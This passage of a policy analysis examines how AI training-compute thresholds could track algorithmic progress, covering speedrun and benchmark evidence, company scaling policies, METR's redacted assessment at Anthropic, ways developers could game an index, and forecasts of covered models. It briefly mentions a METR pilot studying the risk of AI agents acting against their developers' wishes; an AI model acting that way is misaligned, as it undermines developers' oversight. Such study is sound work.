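These figures are falls in cost, but compute thresholds are set in operations. Gundlach estimates that the price of a given amount of computation fell about elevenfold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing the 600-fold fall in cost by 11 leaves about 55-fold, or a factor of 1.8 a year, and part of that comes from running chips closer to their peak speed. The gap between the fall in cost and the fall in operations was even larger in 2024, when Karpathy spent $672 to match the largest version of GPT-2. That was roughly a seventieth of the original cost, but Gundlach estimates that the run still took about a third of the original operations.

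Even that comparison is uncertain, because OpenAI did not report how many times GPT-2 went through its training data. Other accounts give figures from 12 to 100 passes, an eightfold difference in training compute. A reference-model rule partly avoids this problem, since after the first year the threshold depends only on the compute used in the newest reproduction. But calculating a yearly rate to apply to larger models still requires the original figure.

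Newer data also accounts for some of the improvement. In March 2026, a switch to a newer dataset helped cut the nanochat record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy's earlier reproduction matched the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, with about a tenth as much text. But Gundlach points out that this text, a selection of educational web pages, may be unusually close to what HellaSwag tests.

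### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun's target, a loss of 3.28 for a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, is narrower than nanochat's. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the record's early fall from 45 minutes to 3. The record then barely moved for half a year, but by May 2026 it was 81.2 seconds. The students who set that record tried dozens of ideas that failed before they found one that saved 0.6 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

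Then in October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a cut from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The method gives the model hints retrieved from a store of n-grams (short sequences of words or word fragments).

| Date | Training time | Average yearly speedup since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 58 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 6.5 |
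| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 5.8 |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's change | 39.9 seconds | 5.7 |
| October 2026, after Brunborg's change | 6.7 seconds | 12 |

One idea, giving the model hints about common phrases, doubled the average rate of progress for the whole period. If a law had used the speedrun as its reference, the threshold would have fallen to a sixth of its level in a day. But the hints would probably help a large model much less, because it already predicts common phrases well.

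#### One series, two rates

The estimated rate of progress depends as much on the starting date as on any single record. Gundlach's rate of 1.6x a year comes from spreading the roughly 30-fold gain over seven years, starting in 2019 because the 45-minute run in 2024 reproduced a model from that year. Counting from May 2024 gives 6.5x a year.

METR (2026) classified the contest's 77 records up to March 2026, with help from an AI system, and the results largely explain the gap. The first 20 records came mostly from techniques researchers already knew. Over the whole period, techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and new inventions only 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the 31-fold total. Over the 22 months, new inventions alone made training about 1.3 times faster per year. Leading companies were already using many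 of the older techniques, so a threshold for their models should not have fallen when the contestants caught up.

#### Tuning to the target

AI agents can now tune a training method to a public target with little human effort. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks for a related contest. Entrants could change little except the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters. The agents reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. Their search took about 14,000 hours of chip time, none of which counts towards the compute of the winning run.

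Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects that some of its tricks won't carry over to larger models, and Gundlach found slightly larger gains in smaller models. But METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun. A regulator could not tell from the contest results alone which inventions would carry over.

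The contest also measures time rather than operations. This made little difference at first, since Gundlach attributes only a 1.1-fold gain between 2024 and early 2026 to anything other than fewer operations. But in a seven-second run, starting the software and loading the data take up a larger share of the time. Looking up an n-gram also takes very little arithmetic, so even counting operations would miss some of the work.

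The speedrun does handle changes in measurement sensibly, by retiming the old record. Brunborg's list of records gives the 21st as 176 seconds, then 179.8 under new timing rules and 180.8 with newer software. As a result, the next contestant did not seem to have lost ground. Regulators could likewise retest the reference model whenever they changed a test.

### AlgoPerf and the problem of a fixed task

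AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, makes it harder to tune a method to one target. Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organisers test it on eight tasks, including translation and speech recognition, keeping the models, data and hardware fixed. They also test it on altered versions of the tasks that the entrants have not seen. In the first competition, whose results came out in 2024, the winner of one category trained models about 28% faster than the baseline.

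That result doesn't give a yearly rate, because it compares the winner with a chosen baseline rather than with the best method of the year before. If regulators used the same tasks repeatedly, they could calculate a rate for training algorithms. But with models and data fixed, that rate would exclude most other sources of progress, so a threshold based on it would fall too slowly.

### How AI companies have used effective compute

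AI companies have used effective compute to decide when a model needs new safety tests. In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. OpenAI's framework of the same year used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of post-training improvements. All three companies have since rewritten their policies.

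Anthropic informally estimated that post-training adds threefold progress a year, which shows why a separate six-month trigger was useful. At that rate, post-training alone would raise effective compute 1.7-fold in six months and take 15 months to raise it fourfold. A company that kept improving an existing model without repeating its pre-training would therefore reach the six-month trigger nine months before the fourfold one.

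A company can run such a system more easily than a regulator could run a legal index. It knows its own compute and methods, and it compares each model with the last one it fully tested. The count restarts after every full test, so errors don't build up over many years. But each company calculates effective compute in its own way, so a fourfold increase at one may not equal a fourfold increase at another.

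Anthropic has also begun to track capabilities more directly. Since Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, its system cards, the technical reports published with new models, have included an internal version of the ECI, as AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains. A set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means that capabilities are growing faster than before.

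This ratio would make a poor formula for cutting a threshold, because extra compute raises it just as better algorithms do. The scores are also hard for outsiders to check. AB Statistical Consulting had to read them off a chart, and they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Regulators would do better to use the ratio as a signal to measure the threshold again.

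### Five years under each design

Suppose a law starts with the correct threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The true g was 3 before the law passed, stays at 3 for two more years, and is then 10 for three years. Regulators measure exactly but need a year to gather results, so each January they have data only up to the previous January.

The fixed schedule halves the threshold every year. The index divides the threshold by the geometric mean of yearly progress over the latest two years for which regulators have data, and never revises past cuts. The reference-model rule uses the latest known cost of matching the original model.

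| Years since start | Correct threshold | Fixed halving | Re-estimated index | Reference-model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
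| Error after five years | – | 280 times too high | 6 times too high | 10 times too high |

Halving is far too slow here, but no fixed factor would have worked throughout. Dividing the threshold by 6.2 every year would have brought it to the right level after five years, but it would have been about 4 times too low in the second year. Nobody could have known in advance to choose 6.2, either.

The index does best partly because the example assumes exact measurements. If every estimate of yearly progress were too low by a factor of 1.5, perhaps because the index misses some gains from post-training, the errors would compound and the threshold would end up 46 times too high. If regulators using a reference model overestimated its cost by the same factor every year, because they never found the cheapest method, the threshold would end up only 15 times too high.

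Most of the reference-model rule's error comes from the delay. Regulators can correct for this by dividing the year-old compute figure by the factor it fell by in the latest year they have measured. In the example, the threshold would then be wrong only in the third year, when it would be about 3 times too high because progress had just sped up.

The correction makes the rule more sensitive to a single bad measurement. If regulators measured the cost correctly one year and overestimated it threefold the next, they would also underestimate the yearly fall threefold, and the next threshold would be 9 times too high. They could reduce this risk by averaging the yearly fall over several years, but they would then be slower to notice a change of pace.

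### A fixed schedule with regular corrections

A law could lower the threshold by a default factor every year and have regulators reset it every second year using the cost of the reference model. If that figure was a year old, they would divide it once by the default factor to bring it up to date.

Applied to the same five years, this combination gives the following results:

| Default yearly cut | Error after five years without rebasing | Largest error with rebasing every two years |
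|---|---|---|
| Divide by 2 | 280 times too high | 25 times too high |
| Divide by 3 | 37 times too high | 11 times too high |
| Divide by 10 | 11 times too low | 3 times too low |

Rebasing helps in every case, but the default still matters because the data are old and regulators act only every two years. A reporting law with heavy duties could use a default of 2 to 4, and a ban could use about 10. If regulators missed a rebasing, the default cuts would continue. Developers would lose some certainty, because they would know the exact threshold only for the year after each rebasing. For later years, they would know only what the threshold would be if regulators found nothing unexpected.

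Annual rebasing would be more accurate but would give developers less notice. A law could instead keep the two-year interval and require an early rebasing if an index like the ECI suggested that the pace of progress had changed. The index would affect the timing of a cut but not its size, so a false alarm or a revision of the index's method would do little harm.

To rebase the threshold, regulators should use several reference models rather than one, with training compute as close to the threshold as they can afford. They should measure the effort needed to match each model in operations, not time or money. If one model suddenly took a sixth as many operations to match, as in the speedrun, they could check whether the same technique worked on the others before lowering the threshold. If the estimates differed between models, a reporting law could use the median and a ban could use the lowest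 credible figure.

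## Who should calculate the index?

A government body with the legal power to demand data should be responsible for the index and pay independent researchers to do most of the calculation. No existing organisation could do the whole job alone. Governments can make companies hand over figures but have little experience of measuring algorithmic progress. The research groups with that experience depend on public data or on the companies' goodwill. In autumn 2026, METR got unusually deep access to data at Anthropic, but the company redacted the estimates that an index would need most.

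### What a custodian needs

The custodian, the body that calculates, publishes and revises the index, needs to know the training compute of old and new models, counted the way the law counts it, and those models' scores on the same tests. It also has to know about companies' unpublished methods, because these can make a threshold out of date before outsiders learn why. Finally, it needs money for experiments. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed that regulators fund such experiments themselves. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for twenty runs of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $14 million.

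Only part of the data an index needs is public, because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute or efficiency gains. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive and says the company shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it. Epoch AI estimates the missing figures, but errors in these estimates can distort an index, as they did in an early version of Scher's analysis.

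Companies' own reports don't solve the problem. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models.

### The candidates

The European Commission has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must record their training compute and describe their training methods, and the Commission's AI Office can request these records. The Commission can fine a company that refuses or supplies misleading information. It can draw on a scientific panel of independent experts and the Joint Research Centre, its in-house research service, which has studied compute thresholds.

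The Commission's power to request further information, however, is meant for checking compliance with the Act, so a company might argue that it doesn't extend to an index. Models that a company uses only internally may fall outside the Act. The Commission also faces pressure from governments that want a higher threshold. It would be safer for the Joint Research Centre to calculate the index and for the scientific panel to check it before the Commission sees the result.

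The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has tested both American and Chinese models, so it has some of the necessary skills. But it has worked with companies through voluntary agreements, and the department set it up without the legal power to demand training data. Congress could give it that power. Political independence would be harder to arrange, because the center answers to a department that also promotes American industry.

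California's Department of Technology will review the definition in SB 53 every year, but the law doesn't require developers to send it compute figures. The department mainly oversees the state government's own computer systems. It would probably do better to adopt an index that somebody else calculates.

A treaty body could have the best data. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would see the code and data for every approved run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. But they could publish little of it, because the agreement also restricts the spread of more efficient methods. The governments in charge might also argue over any number that limited their companies.

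Epoch AI has the most relevant experience, but it has no legal right to companies' data, and it has taken money from companies whose models it measures. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard math problems, and their contract kept Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Nothing suggests that either company influenced an estimate of algorithmic progress. But in *Rosetta Stone*, the choice of which Llama family to rely on could change g from 4 to 20, so even honest judgments would look suspicious if a company with a stake in the result were paying.

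A private group also can't safely make the final decision on a legal duty. In 1936, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 2025, the Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company does much of the calculation but the Federal Communications Commission decides the charge. Epoch AI or a similar group could likewise propose the index figure, and a public agency could adopt it.

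### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is probably the closest an outside group has come to doing a custodian's job. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR's own list of the data it saw, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, includes:

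- metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning;
- the training compute used in each;
- benchmark scores for internal models;
- forecasts for a future model.

This covers most of what a custodian needs, and the work took about half a person-year. At the same rate, a custodian could review six developers a year with three or four full-time staff, although it would need more staff to run its own experiments.

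METR estimated that Anthropic's recent pace of progress was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

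Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table describing in general terms what it had to leave out.

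Anthropic's reason is serious, because a rival that learned which stage of training had improved most would know where to look for its own gains, and a law meant to contain dangerous capabilities should not help spread them. But outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

#### Why the published figures can't replace the redacted ones

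METR's published figures are for capabilities, so anyone using them to set a threshold cut would have to convert them into training efficiency. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains how the two are related in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace while capabilities improve twice as fast, all the extra growth has to come from better methods, which Cotra estimates would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

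If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the new efficiency factor is:

g_new = (g × c)^s / c

Here g is the old efficiency factor, c is the yearly growth factor for training compute, and s is the speed-up in capabilities. Suppose g and c are both 3 and s is 2. Effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. Training compute still supplies a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of 27 for better methods.

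| Speed-up in capabilities (s) | Origin of the figure | New efficiency factor, if g and c were both 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Lower figure that would not surprise METR | 6 |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate from all developers' models | 7 |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate from Anthropic's index | 22 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgment | 27 |
| 3 | Higher figure that would not surprise METR | 240 |

The range from 6 to 240 is even wider than Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50, so nobody could responsibly set a cut from METR's public figures. The redacted estimates would be a better basis, but they might not be enough to set the number either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. A custodian would therefore need experienced staff as well as access to the evidence. It would also need data from other companies,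 because progress at one laboratory doesn't show what a newcomer needs to catch up.

### Access on the company's terms

METR had access only because Anthropic agreed to it. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A custodian that relied on companies for access might hesitate to publish a figure that one of them disliked.

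Companies have had more control than this in some arrangements. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary (METR, 2026).

In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and office space, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication.

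OpenAI set similar terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could do more harm to an index than to a risk report, because a late figure might miss the date when the threshold is due to change.

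Funding is also unsettled. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR took no payment for its assessment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

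*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic.

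The point about authority is correct and is enough to rule out voluntary access as the basis for a legal index. The doubts about independence are weaker, since METR later publicly criticised Anthropic over its August risk report. METR also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Still, a custodian whose figures determine who must obey a law should meet the accountants' standard.

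A custodian would also have to use the same procedure at every company. METR tried this on a small scale in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, so it did not produce an index, but it shows that rivals will sometimes accept a common procedure.

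### How developers could move the index

Companies that supply the data for an index have reasons to shape the result. Banks once helped set Libor, a benchmark interest rate, by reporting what they would have to pay to borrow. Some adjusted their reports to benefit their own trades, and from 2012 regulators fined Barclays and several others. An AI developer close to the threshold would want it to stay high, while a large developer already covered by the law might want it to fall far enough to burden smaller rivals.

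The easiest way for a company to keep the threshold high is to delay disclosure. Suppose the published model that matches the reference model with the least compute took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but a company has an unreleased model that matches it with only 10^25. If the company waits until just after the custodian's cut-off date to release the model, the threshold stays three times as high as it should be for another year. The company has broken no rule, and it may have had good commercial reasons to wait.

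Mowshowitz writes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With the formula above and the same assumptions, this would raise the efficiency factor from 14 to 22. After three yearly cuts, the threshold would be almost four times lower than with the original factor.

A company can also influence how people read a figure without changing it. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have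 told readers more.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy used a doubling of the pace as a trigger. In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A legal threshold would create the same temptation whenever an estimate came close to a figure that had serious consequences.

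Companies could also adjust their compute figures, even within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts. If the reported compute is 30% too high for the old model and 30% too low for the new one, the measured efficiency gain is 1.3 / 0.7, or almost two, times the true gain. But a company that understated compute to stay below the threshold would make its model look more efficient, which could lower the next threshold for everyone, including itself.

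The choice of companies can strongly affect the result. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If participation were voluntary, the index could change simply because a company dropped out.

### Workable rules

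No law yet sets rules for such an index, so the rules below are suggestions based on these problems and on how governments handle economic statistics.

The law should fix the calendar. The custodian could collect data on every model that had finished training by 30 June, publish the index on 1 October and change the threshold on 1 January. Counting models when they finish training instead of when they are released would remove most of the benefit of delaying a release. The custodian should add half a year's default cut to allow for the six months between the cut-off and the new threshold. If the index came out late, the default cut would apply on its own. Nobody outside the custodian should see the index before it is published, because a developer with advance notice could rush to start a large training run.

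If the index is revised, there needs to be a clear rule about which version counts. American income-tax brackets follow a chained price index that the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises for months after it first appears. The tax law uses the latest values available on the day the Bureau first publishes the August figure, and later revisions don't change anyone's tax bill. A compute threshold could work the same way. Developers would follow the threshold in force when their run began, and the custodian would use the revised data to recalculate the next threshold from the base year. A ban would need an exception for large errors. If the threshold turned out to be more than, say, three times too high, the custodian should correct it immediately for runs that had not yet started.

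Companies should not be able to redact anything they give the custodian. The custodian would decide what to withhold from the public, and would have to protect the companies' secrets when publishing averages too, because an average can reveal them. Suppose it published the geometric mean of two companies' efficiency factors. If the result was 6 and one company knew its own factor was 4, it could work out that its rival's was 9. Including more companies would help, but only a few train the largest models. The custodian could also round the threshold to the nearest half power of ten, such as 10^25 or about 3 × 10^24. Rivals would learn less, and rounding would change the threshold by at most a factor of 1.8.

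It should also publish a second index calculated only from public data. This would show how much the official figure depended on evidence that outsiders couldn't see. If the two diverged widely, the legislature could ask for a confidential briefing. For METR's report, Mowshowitz thinks Congress should go further and subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence.

Two teams should calculate the index separately from the same confidential data before the custodian publishes it. The custodian should choose the method and publish the code before the data arrive, because METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the same information. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The custodian could run one such test by training one small model with a company's new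 method and another with its old one. The result might not hold for the largest runs, but it could expose a method that does not work at all.

Anyone should have 30 days to challenge a figure because the data were wrong, the calculation contained a mistake or the custodian departed from its published method. An independent panel would then have 60 days to decide. The two periods would just fit between 1 October and 1 January. Objections to the method itself should wait for a scheduled review, or companies could delay every cut by proposing a different formula. Outside researchers need the same right to challenge as developers, since few companies would complain that a threshold was too high. A company that relied on confidential evidence would have to show the panel all its relevant results, including those that weakened its case.

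## Which models would a falling threshold catch, and when would it stop working?

A compute threshold covers more models every year even if nobody lowers it, because developers keep using more compute. By the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will probably have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Lowering the threshold every year would add smaller models, and older ones unless the law exempted them. A ban stops working once the threshold is so low that a few chips can reach it, because governments can't reliably find clusters that small.

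### How many models pass a fixed threshold

The 2028 forecast comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The table gives the paper's median estimates of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
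| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They first projected how much compute the world would use for AI, assuming it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of the total, and the next tenfold band took about 9%. Because the size of the largest model was also uncertain, they let its share vary between 5% and 50%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values to produce the ranges.

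As a check, Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens this check. Their counts also don't directly show how many models a law would cover, because some of the models are available only in China, and others generate video and may not count as general-purpose.

The latest public count fits the forecast so far. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it can't rule out. But the newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum and can't be used to test the forecast for 2026. Only two listed models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

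A separate projection gives similar numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario, 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. These figures include each large training run only once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model, count as one. A law that treated every post-trained version as a new model would cover many more.

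### What yearly cuts would add

Suppose a law had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and lowered it to 10^25 by the end of 2028, dividing it by about 3.2 each year. On Kumar and Manning's median figures, the number of models above the threshold would grow from 24 to 165. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, the number would still grow to 81, so the cuts would roughly double the number of models covered.

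Further cuts would add models much faster. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as had passed 10^25. Fewer than half of the 324 met its criteria for a notable model, such as many citations or a million monthly users. Forecasts based on notable models therefore become less reliable as a threshold falls.

The next table shows how many yearly cuts a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need to reach some well-known models, if the law applied to existing models.

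| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cuts needed, dividing by 2 | Dividing by 3 | Dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Most of these would be mistakes. The cuts reflect what developers can do with the newest methods, but an old model keeps the capability its own methods gave it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If g is 3, matching its training run with the methods of January 2027 would take only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or one three-hundredth of a 10^26 threshold set then. Yet two threefold cuts to that threshold would bring GPT-4 under the law.

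### Exempting older models

A law can avoid this by judging each model against the threshold in force when its training began. Under that rule, a model that was below the threshold in 2028 stays exempt in 2030, when the same compute would produce a more capable model. A single cut-off date is simpler, but it exempts only models trained before the law began. Each later cut to the threshold still catches newer models that were below the threshold when they were trained.

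The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that were already on the market when its duties for such models began in August 2025, although Kumar and Manning thought it might not. Article 111 of the Act as adopted gives providers of those models until August 2027 to comply.

Any exemption also needs a limit on further training, or a developer could keep improving an old model indefinitely without ever coming under the law. MIRI's draft agreement sets the limit at 10^23 FLOP, about 0.5% of the compute used to train GPT-4. A limit of 10% would be too loose, since OpenAI probably used less than that to turn GPT-4o into the much stronger o1. For a reporting law, the only penalty for exceeding the limit could be that the model counts as new.

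### The case for raising the EU threshold

Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and lowering it only as "a last resort". Their paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, is an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre and gives their own views, not those of the Centre or the European Commission.

One view is that the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and some projections had hundreds of models passing it by 2026. Each assessment may take a lot of expert time, so a regulator with too many models would examine all of them badly. Duties on less advanced models could also keep small developers and research institutions out of the European market. Because the compute used for leading models grows four- to fivefold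 a year, a threshold that follows them has to rise. If regulators reviewed it every six months, they would have to allow for that compute doubling between reviews.

Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities will spread to cheaper models. They want regulators to deal with this mainly by means other than lowering the threshold, because a lower threshold could catch many old systems, and the date rules needed to exempt them would complicate the law. The Act already provides one alternative by letting the Commission designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Society may also learn to cope with capabilities that were once risky.

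A threshold defined relative to the largest model would catch roughly the intended number of models. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest so far, with 90% ranges from 6 to 35.

#### Reviews and experiments

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how efficient training has become. Regulators would publish the expected range of future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and developers need to plan. An emergency procedure could deal with sudden breakthroughs. In the body of the study, Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert office that assesses the threshold continuously, which would respond faster but give companies less certainty.

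They also ask whether regulators could pay for their own ablation studies, experiments that remove one technique at a time to measure how much it contributed. Outsiders have little evidence about efficiency in the largest runs because these experiments are so expensive. Public funding for them would be just as useful to a government that wanted to lower its threshold.

#### The reply from those who want to hold capability constant

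People who want the threshold to keep covering the same capability can accept that regulators are short of staff and still disagree. A model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon does not become safer when 200 other models surpass it. It may become more dangerous, since many more developers can afford to make one. Barnett therefore argues that a ban's threshold must fall once developers can train such a model below it. Judging models by the threshold in force when their training began would exempt most of the old systems that worry Erben and colleagues, and would take only one sentence of law. Designating models individually is a poor substitute for lowering the threshold, because the Commission has to find each model first.

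Erben and colleagues also write that the threshold might have to fall if efficiency began to improve faster than training compute grew. In 2025 they believed compute was still growing faster, which was true if g was 3. If g is 10, as Epoch AI later guessed, efficiency is now improving about twice as fast as compute is growing. But much of that gain may be catch-up progress, which doesn't help the leading developers, so the condition for lowering the threshold has arguably, but not clearly, been met.

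The disagreement is mostly about the law's purpose, which Erben and colleagues treat as a question for policymakers. Their argument is stronger than the reply for the AI Act, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but weaker for a ban or a law about one specific danger. A reporting law could also use two thresholds, with a rising one for full risk assessments and a falling one for a simple notice to the regulator. This would limit the regulator's workload without ignoring the smaller models.

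### From data centres to two servers

MIRI estimates that a run at a low threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. It would take 730 days on 16 H100 chips, which fit in two standard servers. The other rows scale these figures down.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1 million | 730 days | 32 years |
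| 10^23 | $100,000 | 73 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^22 | $10,000 | 7 days | 4 months |
| 10^21 | $1,000 | 18 hours | 12 days |
| 10^20 | $100 | 2 hours | 28 hours |

These times are optimistic for anyone trying to evade a ban because they assume that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues report that real training runs usually achieve 20% to 60% of the peak, so the true times could be two to five times longer. A developer could recover about half of the loss or more by using 8-bit numbers.

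A ban's threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 after 4.2 years if it fell threefold a year, and after two years if it fell tenfold a year. Someone could then violate the ban in about a week with two servers.

#### Why monitoring fails

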